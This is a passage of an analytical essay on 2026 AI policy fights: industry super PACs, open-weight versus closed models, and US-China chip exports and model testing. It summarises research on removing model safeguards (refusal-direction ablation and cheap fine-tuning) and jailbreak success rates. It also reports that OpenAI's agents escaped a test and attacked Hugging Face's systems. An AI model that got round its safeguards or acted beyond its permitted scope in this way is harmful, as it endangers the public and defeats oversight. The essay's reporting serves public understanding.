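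Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in all, half of it in 2026. They never gave the second $25 million, and Brockman did not announce the change. The public learned of it on 30 September, when The New York Times reported on the message (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He wrote the message before the primary, although Bloomberg dated his withdrawal to after the Bores race. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his withdrawal to the staff, and Brockman's own explanation also suggests this.

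Some employees also donated their own money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him. Anthropic's employees gave in line with their chief executive. In July, a group of OpenAI staff pledged more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to oppose Leading the Future.

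Leading the Future still had more than $20 million at the end, so the lost donation did not leave it short of money. Staff pressure may have had a greater effect on OpenAI's positions. Employees had objected to its support for SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped that support and endorsed SB 315, the state's audit bill. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the employees influenced OpenAI, though it may also have noticed that voters wanted regulation.

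Unlike most critics, these employees knew what OpenAI was doing, and OpenAI needed them to keep working there. A researcher who disliked its politics could move to Anthropic or Google, so competition for staff may have strengthened their position without any rival company having to make their argument for them. They objected to how OpenAI used its influence, but many of them would still benefit if it sold more AI, so their interests were not wholly separate from the company's.

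The campaign also involved deception. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, identified several anonymous accounts on X promoting the industry's case, and Build American AI then admitted that one of its contractors was behind them. Again, the discovery did not come from a competing developer.

### Demands that neither network made

Public First made it safer for legislators to support regulation, because anyone Leading the Future attacked could now hope for help. It gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a seat in the House. It also helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both men know from experience which objections companies raise to such laws and which hold up, so Public First improved the chances of informed disagreement in Congress.

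But its donors and strategists chose whom to protect. Foushee, who was defending her seat against a progressive challenger, co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Common Dreams, citing The Lever, reports that the commission's five members had received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. If the members listen only to the two networks, they will hear real disagreement about audits and state powers, but only from people who want American companies to build more advanced AI. Bloomberg described both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI".

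In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. "This is the existential crisis of our time," he said. Bernie Sanders was planning a bill along similar lines. Neither network's platform included a ban or a pause, and Anthropic justified its February gift partly by the need to keep America ahead in the AI race.

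Voters were more pessimistic than either network. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. These results don't show that most people agreed with El-Sayed, because someone who expects AI to do harm may be worried about electricity bills or a job, and may want the government to deal with those problems without stopping research. In a 2025 Gallup poll that comes closer to measuring views on pace, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

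Lindblom expected business to keep questions like these off the agenda, but in this election it failed to do so. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Brown, the senator whom Fairshake had helped to defeat, won in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres. Other candidates talked about inequality and human extinction. The industry's money may count for more in Congress, where stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Its opponents would therefore need only 41 senators to block it.

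## Open-weight and closed developers

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other companies and organisations signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers can use it only through a service. Four days before the letter, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

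In this dispute, two of Lindblom's requirements conflict. Critics need to know enough about a decision to find its faults, and someone must be able to reverse the decision if the critics are right. Publishing a model's weights helps critics find faults, but no one can reverse the release afterward.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

The company that runs a closed model can suspend a tester's account, change the model between tests, or withdraw it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a coding model that many academic papers had relied on, and it kept access open for researchers only after they complained. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same, so anyone who doubts a published result can repeat the test.

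Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let many researchers examine a model's behaviour and find its vulnerabilities. It gives no example, but *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, is a good one. The researchers gave 13 open-weight chat models harmful and harmless requests and recorded the numbers each model computed internally as it processed them. They then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which left a single pattern. Erasing that pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

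This required reading and altering the models' internal calculations, which nobody can do through a chat window. The 13 models came from several developers, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, so the weakness lay in a kind of safety training that these rivals shared and had little reason to criticise. Closed models may have the same weakness, but outsiders cannot examine their internal calculations to check.

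Open-weight models can also help after an accident. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate July's attack by OpenAI's agents after a commercial model's safeguards blocked the work.

### What nobody can take back

Arditi and colleagues published a method for removing a model's safeguards that takes little compute. A closed developer that learns of such a method can change its service the next day, while an open-weight developer can release a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

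Dario Amodei made this argument in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, which the company published three days after the letter. He wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. The letter's signatories concede most of this, accepting that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

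The government's power to intervene also depends on who holds the weights. If thousands of people had already downloaded the models that Anthropic had to suspend in June, the government's order could have stopped the company from offering the models but would not have affected the downloaded copies. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would have the same limit.

Closed models are less secure than this comparison suggests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, training it further on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the July attack on Hugging Face did not involve open weights. Keeping a model closed limits what outsiders can do with it but does not protect the public from the developer's mistakes.

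The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that it does. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He expected cybersecurity to work the same way, because widely available AI would help people harden every system. Amodei worried that attackers would have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

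The lawyers in Zuckerberg's example argue before a judge, and the loser can appeal. People exposed to a new pathogen have no comparable protection. His argument is more convincing for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, although many organisations are slow to install the fix. On biological risks, he proposed controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments, and wrote that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", society should adjust its strategy. The city corrected its bus lane this way, but the method is a poor one when the first harmful example could be a pandemic and nobody can recall the model that helped to cause it.

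Amodei's alternative was mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. OpenAI had already done similar testing on its gpt-oss models. Before publishing their weights in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It judged that this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. Such a test is useful evidence, but it cannot cover techniques that people invent after release.

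The same test would be harder for open-weight developers to pass. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 requests for the recipe. A closed developer could submit the model with its filter, but an open-weight developer would have to pass without the filter because users could delete it. If releasing the weights is more dangerous, the test should be harder for those developers, but Anthropic would also gain from a rule that delayed its open-weight competitors.

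### Release strategies and stated positions

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open-weight AI. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model that needs them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has, and free alternatives could force them to cut prices.

| Company | Releases | Position on open weights |
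|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama weights from 2023; closed Muse Spark, April 2026; open-weight Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Called open source necessary, 2024; stressed the risks, 2025; asked for fewer barriers, August 2026 |
| Mistral | Open weights from September 2023; some closed models from February 2024 | Signed the letter, July 2026 |
| Nvidia | Publishes open-weight models; agreed to buy Hugging Face, September 2026 | Led the letter, July 2026 |
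| OpenAI | Mainly closed; open-weight gpt-oss, August 2025 | Signed after publication, July 2026 |
| Google | Closed Gemini; smaller open-weight Gemma models from February 2024 | Signed after publication, July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Closed Claude models | Did not sign; opposed a ban and asked for tests, July 2026 |

The first signatures fit the theory that companies selling closed models resist open ones fairly well. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta's best model was closed at the time and Microsoft resells OpenAI's. But OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the three leading closed developers that had not. This suggests that selling closed models is not enough to make a company resist open ones.

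But OpenAI and Google gave up very little by signing. The letter did not ask them to publish anything, and refusing would have exposed them to the accusations that Anthropic faced. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that Anthropic was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors that threatened its business, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Amodei had rejected a ban on open models, which would have protected Anthropic most directly from those competitors in the American market. The measures he supported instead, including tighter chip controls and mandatory testing, could still slow the Chinese companies down.

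Investment did not determine companies' positions either. Amazon signed the open-weights letter even though it was Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Amazon also rents out computing power, so it can profit whether its customers use open models or closed ones.

Meta's position has changed the most. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". He also said Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models. By July 2025 he was emphasizing the risks more (Fortune, 2025). According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, Llama 4's poor reception that spring led Meta to change its strategy. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

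Four months later Zuckerberg published an essay that again argued for openness. The model Meta released that day, Muse Glimmer, is small enough to run on a computer with one graphics card, but the company also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Zuckerberg asked for fewer restrictions on training data and for the freedom to train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. Both changes would help a company trying to catch up. Meta's decisions about what to release seem to have depended more on its competitive position than on any settled view of the danger.

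Meta's opposition to regulation was steadier than its commitment to open models. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when it was giving away its best models. In 2025 it opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that any policy delaying American models "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. If openness had been the main reason for Meta's objections, they should have weakened when it moved to a closed model, but there is little sign that they did.

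The number of signatures on the letter is also weak evidence that its claims are true. Many of the signatories build products on open models or sell the hardware that runs them. If their errors correlated at 0.5, all 270 would provide about as much evidence as two independent judges. Amodei's reply was therefore useful because he disputed the letter's factual claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. But he offered little more evidence than the signatories had, and wrote that testing should settle such questions.

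### Who signed the European Code of Practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers a check on whether the line between open and closed explains the companies' politics. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the most advanced models. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they obey the law. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

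OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So did Mistral, although its chief executive had joined other European business leaders the same month in asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that the copyright rules went too far.

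Mistral publishes model weights and still signed the code, so publishing weights did not in itself make the code unworkable. The safety chapter poses the most difficulty for open-weight developers, because they cannot monitor or correct the copies that other people run. Yet xAI, which had published the weights of an older Grok model, accepted only that chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, and 11 of them later signed the open-weights letter.

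A company's customers may explain more about whether it signed. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to European businesses, which want suppliers that can show they comply with the law. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and has fought the EU for years over privacy and competition. xAI's objection suggests that copyright mattered as well. Companies also signed because signing brought advantages, so a signature is poor evidence of their views on safety.

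### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million AI models, and developers use it to find, compare and adapt them. The letter that Nvidia had promoted six weeks earlier warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. He had also called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

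Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would support models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a worry that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. The companies expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

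The purchase could also deprive the public of a critic. Hugging Face had spotted a problem in SB 1047 that the large developers had little reason to notice, and in July 2026 it disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips. Under Nvidia's ownership, Hugging Face might still report such an attack, but Nvidia would risk losing OpenAI's business.

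### What the dispute changed in law

The EU's AI Act exempts developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the technical documentation it otherwise requires. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta lobbied for exemptions for open-source systems, but its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Llama's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a kind of restriction that disqualifies a model under the Commission's guidelines. The exemption therefore helps small open-source developers much more than it helps Meta.

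American policy has also restricted open models less than closed ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May. In early August 2026, Trump officials told developers that open-weight models would not go through the government's voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). This came within two weeks of the letter, which may have influenced the decision, although the administration had its own reasons to favour American open models.

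Officials can download any published model and test it themselves, so they could still learn of its dangers despite the exemption, but only after release, when it is too late. A warning before release is more important for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still act on a later warning.

### Harms that do not depend on the release

Both sides raised dangers that would exist whether or not developers published their weights. Amodei's main concern was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, and he called it irrelevant whether those models were open. Zuckerberg discussed unemployment, government surveillance and the loss of human control over AI. He also criticised his competitors on a question close to a grand issue, writing that he did not understand why anyone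 who believed AI would eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future" and warning against laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg's remedy was to distribute superintelligence widely, and Meta hopes to sell it or give it away. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that "access is not power", since a personal agent from a large platform does not give its user control over AI. His own essay does promise one check on Meta. The company's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's voting shares and can replace the directors.

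Neither the letter nor the two chief executives proposed giving independent researchers secure access to the weights of closed models. Such access would have allowed studies like the one by Arditi and colleagues without releasing a dangerous model to everyone. Zuckerberg would share unfinished models with the government, and Amodei wanted mandatory tests, but under either proposal outsiders without an official role would still need the developer's permission.

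Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to pause advanced AI development. He said Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment", according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg had acknowledged that a system able to improve itself might gain more power than everyone else combined. He proposed that Meta and other companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improving AI but reserve most of it for people's own goals.

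## American and Chinese developers

American developers compete with Chinese ones as well as with one another. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, expects no favours from the US government and shares no investors with OpenAI, so the two ought to be freer to criticise each other than two companies in San Francisco. But companies can use foreign competition to argue against regulation at home, because a rule that slows them down may help a foreign competitor that does not have to obey it.

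### The argument that regulation helps China

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think each month gained adds more to national security than oversight could, so a country should win the race first and regulate afterwards. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, replies that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and winning the race protects the country more than hasty releases endanger it.

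Leads in AI have been short. Abiri cites Stanford University's figures from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These figures are old, and people's preferences are a poor measure of a model's skill in biology or hacking. A short lead also weakens the case for strict American rules in one respect. If Chinese developers can match any American model within months, keeping a dangerous model off the American market delays the danger only by those months.

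Some rules slow a developer more than others. Suppose the American lead is 26 weeks and a new law requires three weeks of testing before each release. If researchers work on the next model during the tests, every release comes out three weeks late, and the lead falls to 23 weeks and stays there. A law that also stopped staff from using an untested model inside the company would slow the developer more, because some of their research would have to wait. Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, though he notes that much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules.

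The third assumption is the hardest to test. A government with a six-month lead in finding software flaws could use the time to fix those in its hospitals' computers, which would make the country safer. But this works only if someone makes the repairs, and the model that finds the flaws would also help attackers find them if it were released without safeguards.

### What four companies told the White House

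In March 2025 the White House collected comments for a national AI Action Plan. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, observed that the biggest companies did not all want the same things from the plan. But they shared the premise that America was in a contest it had to win.

| Company | What it asked for | How the contest came into the argument |
|---|---|---|
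| OpenAI | Federal protection from state rules on frontier models; voluntary testing; freedom to train on copyrighted work | State laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; more government testing; 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Chips and stolen models would help China catch up |
| Google | Federal preemption; looser copyright limits; "balanced" export controls | Policy will decide who wins a global competition |
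| Meta | No export controls on open models | Without American open models, the world would build on Chinese ones |

OpenAI made the argument most directly. Lehane (2025), who counted 781 AI bills in the states, wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He was right about enforcement, since a state attorney general would struggle to fine a company in Hangzhou. That is a reason to test Chinese models or keep them out of sensitive uses, both of which Lehane also proposed, but it does not show that the state rules are mistaken.

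Abiri treats the companies' submissions as versions of one argument for deregulation, which fits OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic. Anthropic used competition with China to argue for more oversight of AI, including its own. Abiri quotes it as urging the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but in Anthropic (2025) the sentence continues "at the federal agencies", and the passage is about getting civil servants to use AI. In the same submission, Anthropic argued that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, the government should require developers to test for them. It also disclosed that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with aspects of biological weapons development.

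Yet each company proposed a response to China that would help its own business. Even the chip controls Anthropic supported would slow its cheaper competitors. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, called OpenAI's talk of Chinese models a "competitive play", according to GZERO Media (2025). That October, OpenAI (2025) argued for more power stations by pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and America 51. The comparison is relevant to electricity policy, but it also shows that companies can cite the same rival to support many different requests.

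The argument also appeared in government policy. Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026) describes how Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws tied American dominance to a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked the White House in March to negotiate limits on dangerous systems with Beijing, although an agreement binding both countries would have removed the fear of slowing down alone.

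### Who should be able to buy the chips

The companies split most clearly over whether to sell China the chips that train and run AI models. Anthropic wanted the U.S. government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia introduced for the Chinese market. It said the H20 was weaker than Nvidia's best chips for initial training but excelled at generating text, and that training models by trial and error requires generating huge amounts of text. It also said buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review.

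Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected home market in which to improve its chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the American export controls on chips with the satellite export limits he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But this growth is weak evidence against the controls, because Beijing was also pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

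Anthropic had less reason than most developers to keep quiet about Chinese competition, but it had a reason to avoid offending Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, Amodei nevertheless compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Nvidia prevailed at first. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for chips, but the measure was later dropped from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). In December, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20, in return for a 25% cut for the government. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the conditions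 that followed in January included independent testing of each type of chip and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States.

The Chinese government proved almost as large an obstacle to Nvidia's H200 sales in China as the US government. By May 2026 the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but they held off buying after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter ending in October, which Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts at 2.2% of the company's data-centre revenue. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without explaining why.

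### What the chip dispute left hidden

On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licensing records. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies in about six months, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent received permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025. The approvals for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were less obviously careless. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the Pentagon listed those three briefly in February, withdrew the list, and restored them only in June, after Commerce had approved the sales.

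A *New York Times* investigation linked some approved buyers to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The newspaper also reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia's, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to a Democratic congressman's account in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Huang accepted in closed testimony on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

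Anthropic did not uncover any of these facts through its campaign. It understood what the chips could do and where the written rules had gaps, but it could not see Nvidia's licence applications or visit the data centres of Nvidia's customers. A congressional committee could demand the records, and reporters could find officials willing to talk.

Anthropic's arguments did not create the momentum for new limits either. In late October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denied it, and Huang said he had never believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board. By then Anthropic had been asking for tighter controls for twenty months, during which the government had mostly loosened them.

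The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained three measures on chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more say over exports, and a revised text would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to track where their chips went. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop supplying China with chipmaking machines. Leaders of both parties in the House supported putting chip limits in the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

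Congress tends to attach such measures to the defence bill because the president would find it hard to veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65%. He favours regulation, so his estimate may be optimistic. Nvidia had also begun to make concessions. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking technology and was open to supporting export limits.

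### Testing the other side's models

Rivalry between American and Chinese developers has exposed some faults in AI models. Anthropic reported in its 2025 submission that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of the questions Anthropic asked about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious purpose was clear. Anthropic acknowledged that R1's knowledge was too limited to pose a direct threat to national security. The finding was still useful, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a more capable successor that answered the same questions could be dangerous.

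OpenAI was less careful. Lehane claimed that Chinese models are more willing to explain how to commit crimes, and cited a test by Cisco. Attempts to get round the safeguards succeeded every time against R1, but also 86% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 96% of the time against a Llama model from Meta. OpenAI's newer o1-preview did much better, at 26%. Lehane connected the fault to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property, although models from two leading American companies were nearly as vulnerable.

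Government testers can make fairer comparisons. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Commerce Department, reported on three DeepSeek models. When the testers used a common method of evading safeguards, one model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, others can repeat the work. But the Commerce Department also promotes American AI exports, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Britain's AI Security Institute can test the same weights without anyone's permission, and Britain has less of an AI industry to protect, though Google DeepMind is based in London.

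It is harder for Chinese researchers to check American models. The best American models are closed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. A Chinese institute that suspected a fault in Claude could not openly buy access from Anthropic to look for it. China therefore gives the world's most capable models the least scrutiny, although it has the strongest motive to criticise them.

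Chinese developers have also made promises that outsiders could hold them to. Zhipu AI signed international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers and be more open about them. Neither set of commitments has an enforcement mechanism. Peer review worked rather better in one case, when DeepSeek submitted its paper on R1 to *Nature* and added information about the model's training data and safety in response to the referees' comments. The referees were not commercial competitors of DeepSeek, and the company wanted the journal's approval.

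### Accusations of copying

American developers have accused Chinese ones of distilling American models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

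Outsiders cannot check these figures because Anthropic holds the records of who used its service. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web training data might have contained some text that such models wrote. This does not answer Anthropic's later accusation. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it argued that the copying strengthened the case for chip controls.

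Copying could make the two countries' developers worse critics of each other. If Claude gives confidently wrong advice about a drug interaction and a Chinese model is trained on Claude's answers, that model may repeat the mistake. A doctor who consults both would take their agreement as confirmation. Safeguards may carry over less easily than mistakes, because a company that copies a model's answers to chemistry questions doesn't have to copy its refusals.

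### Official talks

Governments can exchange warnings that competing companies would rather keep to themselves. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

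An incident channel could help if a developer's agents escaped a test and attacked computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A quick explanation might stop the victim's government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But officials can pass on only what they know, and a Chinese victim would have had to wait, as Hugging Face did, for OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents. The channel will work better if both countries also require developers to report such incidents to their own governments.

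### How Chinese companies influence policy

Chinese companies influence the rules, though China has no open lobbying industry like Washington's. Regulators usually publish drafts for comment and consult large firms in private. Some executives also hold political posts. Lei Jun founded Xiaomi, a phone and car maker that now also develops AI models. He sits in the National People's Congress and used the position in March 2025 to call for stronger action against deepfakes.

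China's 2023 rules on generative AI became milder between the draft and the final version, which helped developers. Abiri reports that regulators dropped blanket pre-release licensing and an unrealistic accuracy requirement, but kept security assessments and strict controls on political content. He thinks competition with America influenced the changes, but warns that scholars have to infer the government's reasons from public statements and successive drafts because its deliberations are secret.

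The H200 decision shows part of this process. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a report by The Information that two Chinese ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many of the chips they wanted. Officials were considering whether to let companies import them only if they also bought Chinese chips. The internet companies wanted better chips and Huawei wanted customers, so Beijing was balancing competing business interests, much as Washington does. But Beijing could also tell the buyers to wait, and they did. Lindblom's claim that governments must coax companies applies less well to a state with that much control, though China's leaders, too, depend on private technology companies for growth.

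Chinese companies even commented on American policy. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies on a call, according to a House committee's summary of his testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The comments may have helped officials judge whether the conditions would work. But the buyers had an interest in weak conditions, and the public could not judge their edits because it did not know about them until December. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

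### Different rules as experiments

A more hopeful view of this rivalry is that each country can learn from the other's policies even if the companies never criticise one another honestly. China's rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours, but only for users the company knows to be children.

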